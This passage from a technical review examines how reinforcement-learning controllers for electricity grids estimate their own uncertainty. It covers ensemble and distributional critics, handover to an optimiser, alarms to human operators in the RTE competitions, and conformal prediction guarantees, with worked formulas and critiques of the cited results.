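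## Grid controllers that measure their own uncertainty

Researchers have mostly tested the scores above on games, mazes and simulated robots. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) reports the fullest test on a grid. Its agent runs a distribution network, the lower-voltage grid that carries power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. The agent computes an aleatoric and an epistemic score for each action it proposes, and hands control to an optimiser when the epistemic score is too high. Kanazawa and colleagues used essentially the same epistemic formula in 2022. Both agents rely on critics that predict a distribution of returns instead of an average.

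### Critics that predict a distribution

An ordinary critic predicts 60 for an action that always returns 60, and also for one that returns 20 or 100 with equal probability. A distributional critic distinguishes these actions by predicting quantiles, the levels below which given shares of the returns fall. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction below the target nine times as heavily as one equally far above it, so the prediction settles where about 90% of the targets lie below it.

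The width of one critic's distribution estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and some grid controllers use nothing else. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transient Stability-Constrained Preventive Redispatch*, trained an agent to adjust generators in advance so that the grid stays stable after a short circuit. Generators normally turn in step, but a fault can drive their rotors apart. The critic predicts the distribution of a stability index,

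TSI = (360° − Δδ) / (360° + Δδ)

where Δδ is the largest angle between any two rotors after the fault. A positive index means that the generators stay in step. The randomness comes from two solar plants, whose output the team draws from normal distributions. The agent changes each generator by at most 50 MW at a time and stops when the predicted distribution meets a safety criterion. If it runs out of steps first, it alerts the operator.

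On a modified 39-bus test grid under high load, an average of 95.41% of the sampled states were stable after redispatch. The share stayed above 85% even for the five worst faults. Wang and colleagues call this share "redispatch confidence", but it is a success rate under the assumed variation in solar output. If the grid layout was missing from the agent's training, the predicted distribution could be wrong without becoming wider.

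*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024) uses quantiles to make an agent cautious about voltage. One critic predicts the average power loss, and another predicts the 20% quantile of the return for voltage violations, which four out of five outcomes should exceed. The agent therefore accounts for worse-than-average voltage outcomes, but only of the kinds it encountered in training.

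The agent may also have poor information about the present state of the grid. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a Bayesian filter to correct the load estimates that a trained agent receives. This raised the agent's return without changing the agent, and the advantage was larger when the loads were more uncertain than in training. The filter reduces uncertainty about the load but does not show whether the agent has learned what to do at that load.

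### The actor-critic ensemble of 2022

Kanazawa and colleagues combined distributional critics with an ensemble. Several policy networks, called actors, each propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the highest average rating from the critics. A cautious version counts only the lowest quantiles in this average. With q_{k,i} for the i-th of N quantiles from critic k, the epistemic score is the variance between critics, averaged over the quantiles:

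E(s, a) = (1/N) Σ_i Var_k[q_{k,i}(s, a)]

During training, the agent sometimes looks for an action with a high uncertainty score E instead of a high return. Searching all actions at every step would take too long, so the agent starts from the best-rated action, moves in the direction in which E rises fastest, and picks the most uncertain of several points along that line.

The grid experiment simulated a 34-bus distribution network in PowerGym. The agent set two capacitors, six voltage regulators and two batteries at each of the 24 steps in a day. The reward penalised voltage violations, control errors and power losses. The table gives the average return over ten training runs.

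| Agent | After 4,800 steps | After 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary critic | −122.8 | −27.1 |
| One distributional critic | −91.9 | −38.9 |
| Three distributional critics, exploration by uncertainty | −48.3 | −45.8 |

The ensemble learned fastest, but the simplest agent had the best final return. Kanazawa and colleagues describe the final policies as similar, but the gap between −27.1 and −45.8 is more than three standard errors, based on the standard deviations they report. Both distributional agents got worse after about 13,000 steps, and the team suggests that exploring by uncertainty may be harder in a random environment. Adding critics did not reliably help either. In a separate search task in a simulated cube, ten critics did worse than three (−15.1 against −8.8), which the team found counterintuitive.

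The paper also proposes warning people when the score is unexpectedly high after deployment, but it does not test this use. The grid experiment is therefore evidence only about exploration.

### Two scores from one set of critics

Zhang's critics predict a return that already includes penalties for breaking limits. The reward at each step is

R_λ = R − λC

where R is minus the operating cost and C is the constraint cost, a weighted sum of voltage violations, overloads and failures of the AC power-flow calculation. The multiplier λ rises during training for as long as the violations exceed a tolerance. To obtain many predictions for one action, the method combines an ensemble with dropout. In the smaller of two test networks, five critics with four dropout samples each give 20 return distributions. Each critic learns from its own target, whereas the 2022 ensemble used a shared one, so disagreement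 about later steps can carry over to the present.

The two scores come from comparing these distributions with their barycentre, a kind of average distribution. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For returns, which lie on a line, the squared distance is simply the mean squared difference between matching quantiles, and each quantile of the barycentre is the average over the predictions:

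q*_i = (1/K) Σ_k q_{k,i}

The epistemic score is the mean squared distance to the barycentre, and the aleatoric score is the mean variance within the predictions:

E = (1/K) Σ_k (1/N) Σ_i (q_{k,i} − q*_i)²

A = (1/K) Σ_k Var_i[q_{k,i}]

Here K is the total number of predictions, including the dropout samples. When the quantiles have equal weight, E is the same as Kanazawa and colleagues' formula, written in a different order.

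Suppose three critics predict the quantiles (8, 10, 12), (9, 11, 13) and (4, 6, 8). The barycentre is (7, 9, 11). The critics lie 1, 2 and 3 away from it at every quantile, so the squared distances are 1, 4 and 9, and their mean, E, is 14/3, or 4.67. Each critic's variance is 8/3, so A is 2.67. The variance of all nine numbers pooled into one distribution is 7.33, the sum of E and A.

The scores do not always add up to the pooled variance. If two critics predict (8, 10, 12) and (6, 10, 14), the barycentre is (7, 10, 13), E is 0.67 and A is 6.67. The pooled variance is also 6.67, so the two scores together exceed it by 0.67. E always equals the pooled variance minus the barycentre's variance, which is 6 here. The scores therefore add up only if the barycentre's variance equals the critics' average variance, which happens only when all critics predict the same shape and spread.

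*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the more common split for numerical predictions, in which the epistemic part is the variance of the critics' means. The two parts of this split always add up to the total variance. In the last example, the epistemic part is zero because both critics have a mean of 10, although they disagree about how risky the action is. The Wasserstein score reflects that disagreement, but its E/(E + A) can't be interpreted as the share of the variance that more data would remove.

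Zhang proves that the estimates of E and A converge to the scores of the underlying distribution of networks as the number of sampled predictions grows. These scores are not the error the agent will make.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Both scores rest on an assumption. They treat spread within a prediction as randomness and spread between predictions as lack of knowledge. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, examined what happens when networks that predict a mean and a variance get the mean wrong. The learned variance then absorbs the error:

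learned variance ≈ σ² + (f − f̂)²

where σ² is the true noise, f the correct mean and f̂ the predicted one. If the noise variance is 4 and every network predicts 60 where the correct mean is 50, the learned variance is about 104. The networks agree, so the epistemic score is close to zero, while the aleatoric score is 26 times too high. The team observed the same pattern in an ensemble trained on artificial data, in a region with almost no noise but a function that was hard to learn. An operator with such scores would blame the weather and add a safety margin, when the agent actually needs better training.

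The same team found that ensembles understate even the disagreement they are meant to measure. They trained ten networks on each of 20 freshly drawn data sets and found more overall variation than in an ordinary ensemble of ten, because the ensemble's members all share one data set. In the supervised tests in the last section, training randomness alone gave about 90% of the estimate, so the part an ensemble misses may sometimes be small. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds in safety-critical uses.

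In image recognition, aleatoric and epistemic scores often carry nearly the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and tested most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that give a distribution over predictions, the two scores had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that, as a result, aleatoric scores detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores do.

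Some correlation between the two scores is unavoidable. Ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, and Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Grid data should also produce some correlation, because noisy conditions are harder to learn. If each critic estimates a mean from its own 100 observations, raising the noise variance from 4 to 400 raises the variance between critics from 0.04 to 4, so both scores should rise.

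*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the more basic objection that these two categories cannot cover the many different ideas researchers want to express with them.

Distance-based measures are one response to this criticism. In classification, the usual epistemic score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks estimate the chance that one line trips at 40% and 60%, and the chance that another line trips at 80% and 100%. They disagree by 20 percentage points in both cases, but the entropy-based score is 0.029 bits for the first line and 0.108 bits for the second. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) sets out nine criteria for uncertainty measures, one of which requires the epistemic score to stay the same when all predictions shift by the same amount.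 The paper proves that a score based on Wasserstein distance meets all nine. That score is 0.1 for both lines.

Zhang applies this construction to returns instead of class labels. Adding 10 to every predicted return changes neither score, so both meet the shift criterion. Sale and colleagues gave a proof only for classification and did not run an experimental comparison. Since then, *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) has tested a related measure on sets of probability distributions and found it competitive with entropy-based scores and much faster to compute. *probly* (2026) lists variance-based measures and measures derived from scoring rules as further alternatives to entropy.

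The reply corrects the formulas but not the predictions they use. Sale and colleagues take the distribution over predictions as given, and *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* acknowledges that an inaccurate distribution distorts any score computed from it. The networks that all predict 60 instead of 50 still get an epistemic score near zero under either formula.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of computing the two scores by unrelated methods. They paired a detector based on distance in the learned features with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, and the correlation between the two fell to 0.15. The detector succeeded partly because it was trained on the same kind of image corruption that appeared in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became more severe.

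In Zhang's grid experiments, the aleatoric score rose with the noise in the simulator, and the epistemic score rose under unfamiliar conditions. The experiments did not test whether each score stays roughly level when only the other kind of uncertainty grows, so they do not show that the scores separate the two kinds.

### Unusual days and harmful days

Zhang's larger test network is a low-voltage feeder with 907 buses. The agent controls 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer with adjustable taps, which together require 286 numbers per decision. Each episode is a day of 24 hourly steps. The unusual days include surges in load, drops in solar output, price spikes, noisy measurements, and load and weather records from sources absent from the training data. In tests on the smaller network, the epistemic score generally rose with the degree of falsification in sensor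 readings.

Ageing cables are among the anomalies that motivate the work, but none of these scenarios changes the cables or the network layout. The tests therefore cover unfamiliar inputs but not errors in the grid model, which disagreement between critics cannot reveal.

The next table compares the epistemic score with four standard measures of how far an episode lies from the training data in the actor's learned features. The detection column gives the area under the ROC curve for separating unusual days from ordinary ones. False alarms are the share of ordinary days flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unusual days. The last two columns give each measure's rank correlation with lost reward and with excess constraint cost, both relative to a reference policy. For the epistemic score, the ranges in the first two columns cover ensembles of 5, 7, 9 and 11 critics.

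| Score | Detection | False alarms | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with excess constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic score | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

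For detection alone, the ensemble hardly justifies training the extra critics. With 11 critics it is slightly better than kernel density, a classical method that needs no extra critics, and with seven it is slightly worse. Its main advantage is in ranking the unusual days by harm. If the ranks follow a normal joint distribution, a correlation of 0.61 means that, of two randomly chosen days, the one with the higher epistemic score also has the larger loss of reward about 72% of the time. For excess constraint cost, the figure is about 66%. The four novelty measures are almost useless for this ranking, since a day can be far from the training data and still be easy to manage. Higher novelty scores even tend to go with slightly smaller losses of reward.

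The evaluation doesn't compare the epistemic score with a simple alternative, such as the average predicted return or the aleatoric score. The epistemic score is in squared units of return, so critics will tend to disagree more on days when large penalties are possible, and either alternative might therefore rank the days well too. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 0.61 comes from measuring lack of knowledge and how much from the size of the expected penalties.

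With the default weights, overloading one line by one percentage point adds 1,000 to the constraint cost, while a voltage outside its range by 1% of the nominal value adds only 10. In a test of these weights, Zhang recorded an average loading violation of 5.6 percentage points and an average voltage violation of 0.0046 per unit, which add about 5,600 and 5 to the cost, respectively. The last column of the table therefore almost entirely reflects overloads and is weak evidence about voltage.

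### Handing control to the optimiser

The fallback controller is an optimal power-flow program that finds the cheapest settings for the current hour within the network's limits. It replaces the AC equations with a convex version that is easier to solve, and treats choices such as tap positions as whole numbers. It does not plan ahead, so it might discharge a battery at noon to make power slightly cheaper and leave nothing for the evening peak. It also uses the same measurements and network model as the rest of the system, so a false sensor reading can cause errors in both the fallback controller and the agent.

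To choose the threshold, Zhang runs the agent on a calibration set of held-out states and compares it with a reference policy. A state counts as critical if the agent's constraint cost is too high or its reward too low by a set margin. The threshold τ is then the ε-quantile of the epistemic scores of the critical states, and the controller follows the rule

E(s, a) ≥ τ: use the optimiser
E(s, a) < τ: use the agent's action a

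where ε is the tolerated share of missed detections. With 200 critical states and ε = 0.10, the threshold lies near the 20th-lowest score, so about 180 of the 200 trigger a handover.

| Missed-detection setting ε | Episodes handed over | Critical constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 61.5% | 88.0% |

If the optimiser closes the gap wherever it takes over, handing over a random 61.5% of episodes would remove about 61.5% of the gap. Using the score to choose the same share of episodes removes 88.0%. At the stricter setting, random handovers would remove about 75.8%, compared with 94.0% using the score. The score clearly helps to choose the right episodes, but most of the reduction at either setting would come from using the optimiser so often.

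The setting ε limits misses only among the critical calibration states. It does not limit false alarms, so the rule also hands over harmless states if their scores are as high as those of the critical ones. The critical states came from artificial changes to the daily profiles for load, solar output and price, and they had to exceed the acceptable gap by a factor of three. A milder failure, or one with a different cause, may have a lower score and go undetected more often than ε suggests. Statistical methods can attach a confidence level to such a threshold under stated assumptions, but Zhang's rule has none.

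The size of the score is also partly a design choice. To keep the critics from becoming too similar, the training loss subtracts a bonus for disagreement:

loss = average critic loss − β × average squared difference between the critics' means

The average squared difference between pairs is exactly twice the sample variance of the means, which is usually the main part of E. To see how strongly the weight β matters, replace the quantile loss with a simple squared error. Each critic's distance from the ensemble average then grows by the factor

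1 / (1 − 2βK/(K − 1))

where K is now the number of critics. With six critics, β = 0.1 raises the variance between them by 73%, and β = 0.2 multiplies it by 3.7. The data are the same in both cases. The bonus also acts on states that the agent has already visited, where a good epistemic score should be small.

Changing λ or the starting weights also changes the scale of the scores. Zhang notes that raw scores from separately trained ensembles are not comparable and calibrates a threshold for each ensemble. A grid company would have to repeat the calibration, including the comparison with a reference policy, every time it retrained the agent, and a regulator could not set one maximum score for all agents.

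### What the agent adds

If a controller hands over three quarters of its episodes to an optimiser, why not let the optimiser run the network all the time? On the large network, an offline optimiser that plans ahead kept every limit in all evaluated episodes, with an average reward of −16.53. In the test of penalty weights, Zhang's agent reached about −17.6 at best, an operating cost some 6% higher, and still broke some limits, though it had a better final reward and fewer violations than the other learning methods. The fallback is a different optimiser that plans only one hour at a time, so the offline optimiser's results don't show that the fallback would also keep every limit.

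Zhang also tested the fallback by ranking the unusual episodes by epistemic score and handing a growing share of them over to it, starting with the highest scores. As the share grew, the chance of a high constraint cost and the 95th percentile of that cost both fell consistently. On unusual days, then, the agent gives no safety benefit that would justify keeping it in control.

The remaining argument for the agent is speed. A trained network needs only a few forward passes, while a program with whole-number choices can take a long time to solve on a large grid. Dogoulis and Cordy measured this advantage for switching actions. On the second of their three test grids, their agent earned 94.6% of an oracle's reward in roughly 1/200 of the decision time. On the hardest grid, it was about 2.5 times faster than the specialised agent mentioned earlier, though that agent kept the grid running longer.

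Zhang does not report how long the optimiser takes, and the test network needs only one decision an hour. If the optimiser finishes within the hour, the agent's speed has little value. An optimiser that takes longer can't serve as a fallback unless it has a faster approximate version. Combining the two makes most sense when the optimiser is fast enough for occasional use but too slow or computationally demanding to run for every decision, and when handovers are rare. At the 75.8% handover rate, the agent would save at most about a quarter of the optimiser's computing time. The saving would be larger on ordinary days, since a threshold that catches 95% of the unusual days flags only 6% to 8% of the ordinary ones.

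## Warning a human operator before the agent fails

An agent can also hand a difficult situation to a person instead of an optimiser. An optimiser can act as soon as it has a solution, but a person has to be warned well before the failure to have time to find out what is wrong, compare remedies and, often, arrange the switching by telephone.

RTE's 2021 competition was about agents that warn a human operator before they fail. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways for an agent to communicate its uncertainty. It can show a confidence level with every suggestion and leave the operator to interpret it, or it can raise an alarm only when its confidence is low, which is the approach the competition tested.

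### The attention budget

The agents ran about a third of the 118-bus grid for 24 separate weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line roughly once a day for two to eight hours. At any step, an agent could raise an alarm and name which of three areas it expected trouble in. Alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, and no person intervened. The results therefore measure whether warnings came at the right time, but not whether an operator could have used them.

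Each alarm cost one unit of an "attention budget", a simple model of how much an operator can attend to. The budget refilled by 1.5 units a day, or 1.5/288 per five-minute step, up to a maximum of 3:

α_{t+1} = α_t − 1 if the agent raises an alarm
α_{t+1} = min(3, α_t + 1.5/288) if it does not

An agent with less than one unit left in its budget could not raise an alarm. It could raise three in a row from a full budget, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. The organisers chose these numbers without basing them on measurements of real operators.

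An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that a later warning leaves no time to study the problem and an earlier one is too vague. An agent that survived the whole week got the full 100 points for alarms, no matter how many needless ones it raised. An agent that failed without a valid alarm got −200 points. Alarms made up 30% of the total score and operating costs the other 70%.

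For a failure with a valid alarm, the score depended on the timing and the area. Let d be the distance in minutes from the ideal time, and let F be 1 for the right area and 0.67 otherwise. The formula printed in the paper falls linearly with d, but it does not reproduce the paper's own results. The simulator's code, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, squares the distance instead:

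score = 100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × F

In one November week, the winning agent raised an alarm eight steps, or 40 minutes, before it failed. With d equal to 5, the time factor is 0.96. The alarm got the lower area factor, so the score is 0.96 × 0.67 × 100 = 64, which matches the published result. The linear formula would give 54. The squared version also reproduces the other published scores for valid alarms, with F rounded from two thirds. The code's default setting for the wrong area is one half. At exactly ten minutes before failure, the time factor is zero and the code treats the alarm as missing, which explains why several agents' alarms at that moment earned −200.

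### How the two best agents used their alarms

The winner and the runner-up each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failed weeks, and the runner-up in four. Based on their published results, their alarm scores averaged about 55 and 41 over all 24 weeks. An agent that failed as often but never gave a valid alarm would have scored 0.

The agents were much worse at locating the problem. Of the nine failures with a valid alarm, only one received the full area factor, although a random guess among three areas would be right about a third of the time. In some of the other eight, the agent may have named several areas, which also lowers the score under the simulator's default reward.

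In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the last alarm came exactly ten minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues observed that this often happened right after an attack on a high-voltage line. An overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits for the overload before raising an alarm has almost no chance of giving enough notice.

In the seventh week, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then had no budget for another. It had less than one unit of budget left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. The winner got through the same evening with a sequence of four actions. It failed near the end of that week, but still had enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

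Even the winner's alarms were mostly false. The winning agent raised 0.63 alarms a day on average and kept the grid running for about 132 days in total, so it raised roughly 83 alarms and correctly announced five failures. Even if each of those failures had three valid alarms, the most that a full budget allows in an hour, more than 80% of the alarms would not have been followed by a failure within an hour. Some of these may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would have had to look into them too.

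Neither agent estimated epistemic uncertainty. The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would change the spare capacity on the lines, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best candidates. It raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The search did not account for uncertainty about the steps ahead.

The runner-up chose actions from a prepared list using rules and simulation. Its alarm rule checked for overloads and missing lines, and left at least five steps between alarms. A learned model also predicted how appropriate an alarm would be, and could trigger one if its prediction was above 70%. Adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points in validation. The model learned from examples when to raise an alarm, so its output is closer to an estimated probability that an alarm would be useful than to a measure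 of what the agent had not learned.

### Why a better agent's failures are harder to foresee

To test alarm rules separately from the agent's skill, Marot and colleagues attached the same rules to two agents. One did nothing, and the other was an expert system that simulated many possible actions and took the best. Both failed in all 24 month-long test scenarios. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if the predicted loading exceeded a threshold and there had been no recent alarm.

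| Agent | Failures with a valid alarm, first rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates and acts | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Looking ahead to possible line losses helped the passive agent most. The active agent's gain of three is small enough to be due to chance.

One reason for the difference is that an overload is a weaker sign of failure when the agent can resolve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one line is out and another is overloaded on 20 occasions. If the passive agent fails after 18 of them, raising an alarm every time is correct in 90% of cases. If the active agent resolves 15 of those 18, it fails after only three, and the same alarm is correct in 15% of cases. The 17 false alarms still count against the budget, so the agent may have no alarms left when it does fail.

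The active agent also fails for different reasons. It has already dealt with the simple problems, and the rest may come from a combination of earlier actions or a line loss that leaves it with no good response. A rule that uses the agent's own simulator has a further weakness because the agent avoids actions that the simulator shows to be harmful, so the remaining failures tend to be those that the simulation doesn't reveal or that lie beyond its horizon.

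An epistemic score might detect some of these failures. If it includes uncertainty about later steps, as the uncertainty Bellman equation does, it can in principle warn the operator 35 minutes before the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. It can give hardly any warning if the agent reaches that state only after an unlikely attack. The score would probably work better if the agent computed it separately for each possible line loss.

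### Alerts for particular lines

RTE organised the 2023 competition with the Île-de-France region, using the full 118-bus grid. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, describes how agents had to raise an alert about a particular line if they expected to be unable to handle its loss within the next hour. The agent only has to judge whether it could cope with an attack, and no longer has to predict when the opponent will attack, which it cannot know.

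The default points in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* depend on whether an alert for the attacked line was active when the attack began and on what happened in the following hour.

| Outcome after the attack | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

Let p be the probability of a blackout if the opponent attacks the line. An alert earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p, so an alert pays off when

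p > 1/7

or about 14%. To use this threshold, an agent needs a calibrated probability of failure, so an uncertainty score alone is not enough.

These default points exclude alerts for lines that the opponent doesn't attack. An agent could therefore keep many alerts active and be penalized for few of them, while an operator would see them all.

The baseline agent published by RTE (2023) uses ordinary N-1 analysis. At every step it simulates the loss of each line on the list, ranks the lines by the number of overloads that would follow, and raises alerts for at most the worst 30%. It excludes any line whose loss would leave the highest loading below 99%. The analysis predicts overloads but not whether the agent could relieve them, the same weakness that limited the 2021 rules for active agents.

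RTE (2023) weighted the total score 60% for operation, 25% for alerts and 15% for the use of renewable energy. The three best teams scored as follows.

| Team | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The runner-up scored higher on both operation and renewables, and would have won by about 69 points to 66 without the alert score. Artelys interprets its lead on alerts as a better ability to foresee failures. Its white paper describes modules that choose when to intervene, switch lines, redispatch generators and undo earlier actions, but it does not explain how the agent decides when to raise an alert. The result is therefore little help in determining whether learning, simulation or an uncertainty estimate produced that lead.

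### The costs of missed and false alarms

The threshold of 1/7 is an instance of a general rule. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm compared with staying silent, and c_M the cost of a missed failure compared with a failure that the agent announced. An alarm is worthwhile when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

With the 2023 default points, c_F (for a needless alarm) is 2 and c_M (for an unannounced blackout) is 12. On a real grid, an unannounced blackout does far more harm than six needless alarms. If it does 1,000 times as much harm as one needless alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Alarms raised at a probability just above that threshold would be false about 999 times out of 1,000.

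The formula treats c_F, the penalty for a false alarm, as constant. But a false alarm can make operators slower to act on the next one, and it does more harm when they are already dealing with another problem. The attention budget accounts for operators' limited attention, but it deducts one unit for every alarm, whether it comes at three in the morning or during a storm.

The budget also limits how often a detector can raise false alarms. An agent that checks its own reliability every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If 1% of these produced a separate false alarm, the operator would get nearly three a day, about twice as many as the budget can sustain. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be at most about 0.5% per check, even before counting alarms for real failures. Waiting several steps before repeating an alarm helps, because successive false alarms often have the same cause.

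Infrequent alarms can also be a problem. Marot and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which a person who supervises reliable automation stops following the process closely. When an alarm comes, the operator doesn't know what is wrong or where, and needs longer to respond. Ten minutes' notice may then be far too little, even if it would be enough for someone who had been controlling the grid all morning. The alarm also needs to identify the right area, because an operator sent to the wrong part of the grid can lose the time gained by the early warning.

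A possible remedy is to attach more information to each alarm. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) forecasts transformer overloads with separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It quantifies the significance of a predicted overload with a Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which limits the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. Operators could use this to tell a marginal alarm from a clear one. However, these estimates concern the transformer's load, and an agent can respond badly to a load even when it has predicted that load correctly.

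### What operators do with the information

The most direct evidence from a control room concerns GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. It uses optimisation to find several ways of relieving congestion over the next 24 hours, and shows the evidence for and against each. A human operator makes every decision and carries it out. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it.

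All eight participants completed a set of guided tasks, some with help, with an average success score of 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three operators then worked on broader tasks and rated usability at 92 and workload at almost zero. The team had picked two of these three for their excellent results in the first round, so the ratings may be more favorable than other operators would give. More importantly, none of the tasks included a poor suggestion from the AI. The study shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation, or whether the low workload came from good design or too little checking.

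How much information an operator can use also depends on the time left. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators had uncertain forecasts but time to compare scenarios when planning a day ahead, whereas close to real time the problem was clear but they were under pressure. The team therefore proposes a system that would offer several sets of plans for the day ahead and a single plan in real time, when the operator would narrow the search to a region and the computer would return results within five minutes. In the hours between, the system would keep checking an accepted plan against new forecasts and notify the operator when the plan became less effective.

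If the calculation takes five minutes, a warning 35 minutes ahead would leave time for several attempts, while a warning ten minutes ahead would leave time for hardly more than one. These are proposals for an interface, and Koster and colleagues have not yet measured whether they improve decisions.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, is developing tools to warn operators about the agent itself. Its software includes AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, which uses separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty to predict when a trained congestion-management agent will become unreliable. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, scheduled integration of the project's components at RTE for April 2026 and a final release for March 2027. The project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes protocols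 to measure operators' trust and workload but gives no results from operators.

Evidence on how people cope with wrong advice comes from other fields. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) tested teams that worked with drones in virtual reality. When the AI was wrong and the workload was high, people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time, and those who reported medium confidence about 40%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.16, so the participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they should overrule the AI. Grid operators have years of training and better tools and may do much better, but they can also face stress and misleading advice at the same time.

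When participants reported very low confidence, they were right 31% of the time, while a classifier that read their brain signals was right about 68% of the time. The classifier was useful because its errors differed from theirs. To help an operator who has already accepted a grid agent's mistaken assessment of the grid, the agent's confidence display would also need to make different errors from the operator's.

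Confidence levels can also determine whether the operator or the agent has the final say. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI each gave an answer and a confidence level, and the more confident answer became the joint decision. This works only if both confidence levels are calibrated. An agent that reports 95% confidence in a state unlike any in its training would overrule an operator who was right but only 80% confident.

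## Guarantees from calibration data when conditions stay the same

Zhang's handover threshold limits missed detections among the calibration states, but gives no guarantee about the next state. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, can provide such a guarantee. It takes any prediction or uncertainty score, measures the errors on held-out cases, and adds a margin large enough to cover the error in a chosen share of future cases. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, as long as future cases come from the same conditions as the held-out ones. Weighted, adaptive and robust versions of the method relax this requirement.

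### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version divides the data into two parts, one to train the network and one to calibrate it. Suppose a network predicts the highest line loading after the agent's next action, as Dogoulis and Cordy's does. We want an upper limit that the true loading exceeds in at most 5% of cases, so α = 0.05. The procedure, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, has four steps:

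1. Choose a score that grows with the error. Here it is the true loading minus the predicted one.
2. Compute this score for n held-out cases.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, use the predicted loading plus q as the upper limit.

With 199 held-out cases, k is 190. If the 190th score is 0.06 and the network predicts a loading of 0.91, the limit is 0.97. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite limit.

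The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the n calibration cases and the new case could come in any order with the same joint probability. Assume also that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1 among all n+1 scores. It is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower, because then fewer than k calibration scores lie below it. Therefore

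P(new score ≤ q) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α

and a score of at most q means that the true loading is within the limit. The share of cases in which this happens is the coverage. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to it, which is half a percentage point for 199 cases.

The proof does not depend on how good the network is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as working "without any assumptions at all on the model". A poor network gets a larger margin. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores are random noise, the predictions still reach their target coverage, though they are useless.

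A good uncertainty score therefore still matters, because it widens the margin where larger errors are likely. If we divide each calibration error by the ensemble's spread σ, the margin for a new case becomes qσ. With q = 2.5, the two sets of five critics described earlier, with spreads of 2.2 and 31, get margins of 5.5 and 77.5 on the same predicted return of 61. The resulting interval has a stated error rate, which the ensemble's spread alone did not.

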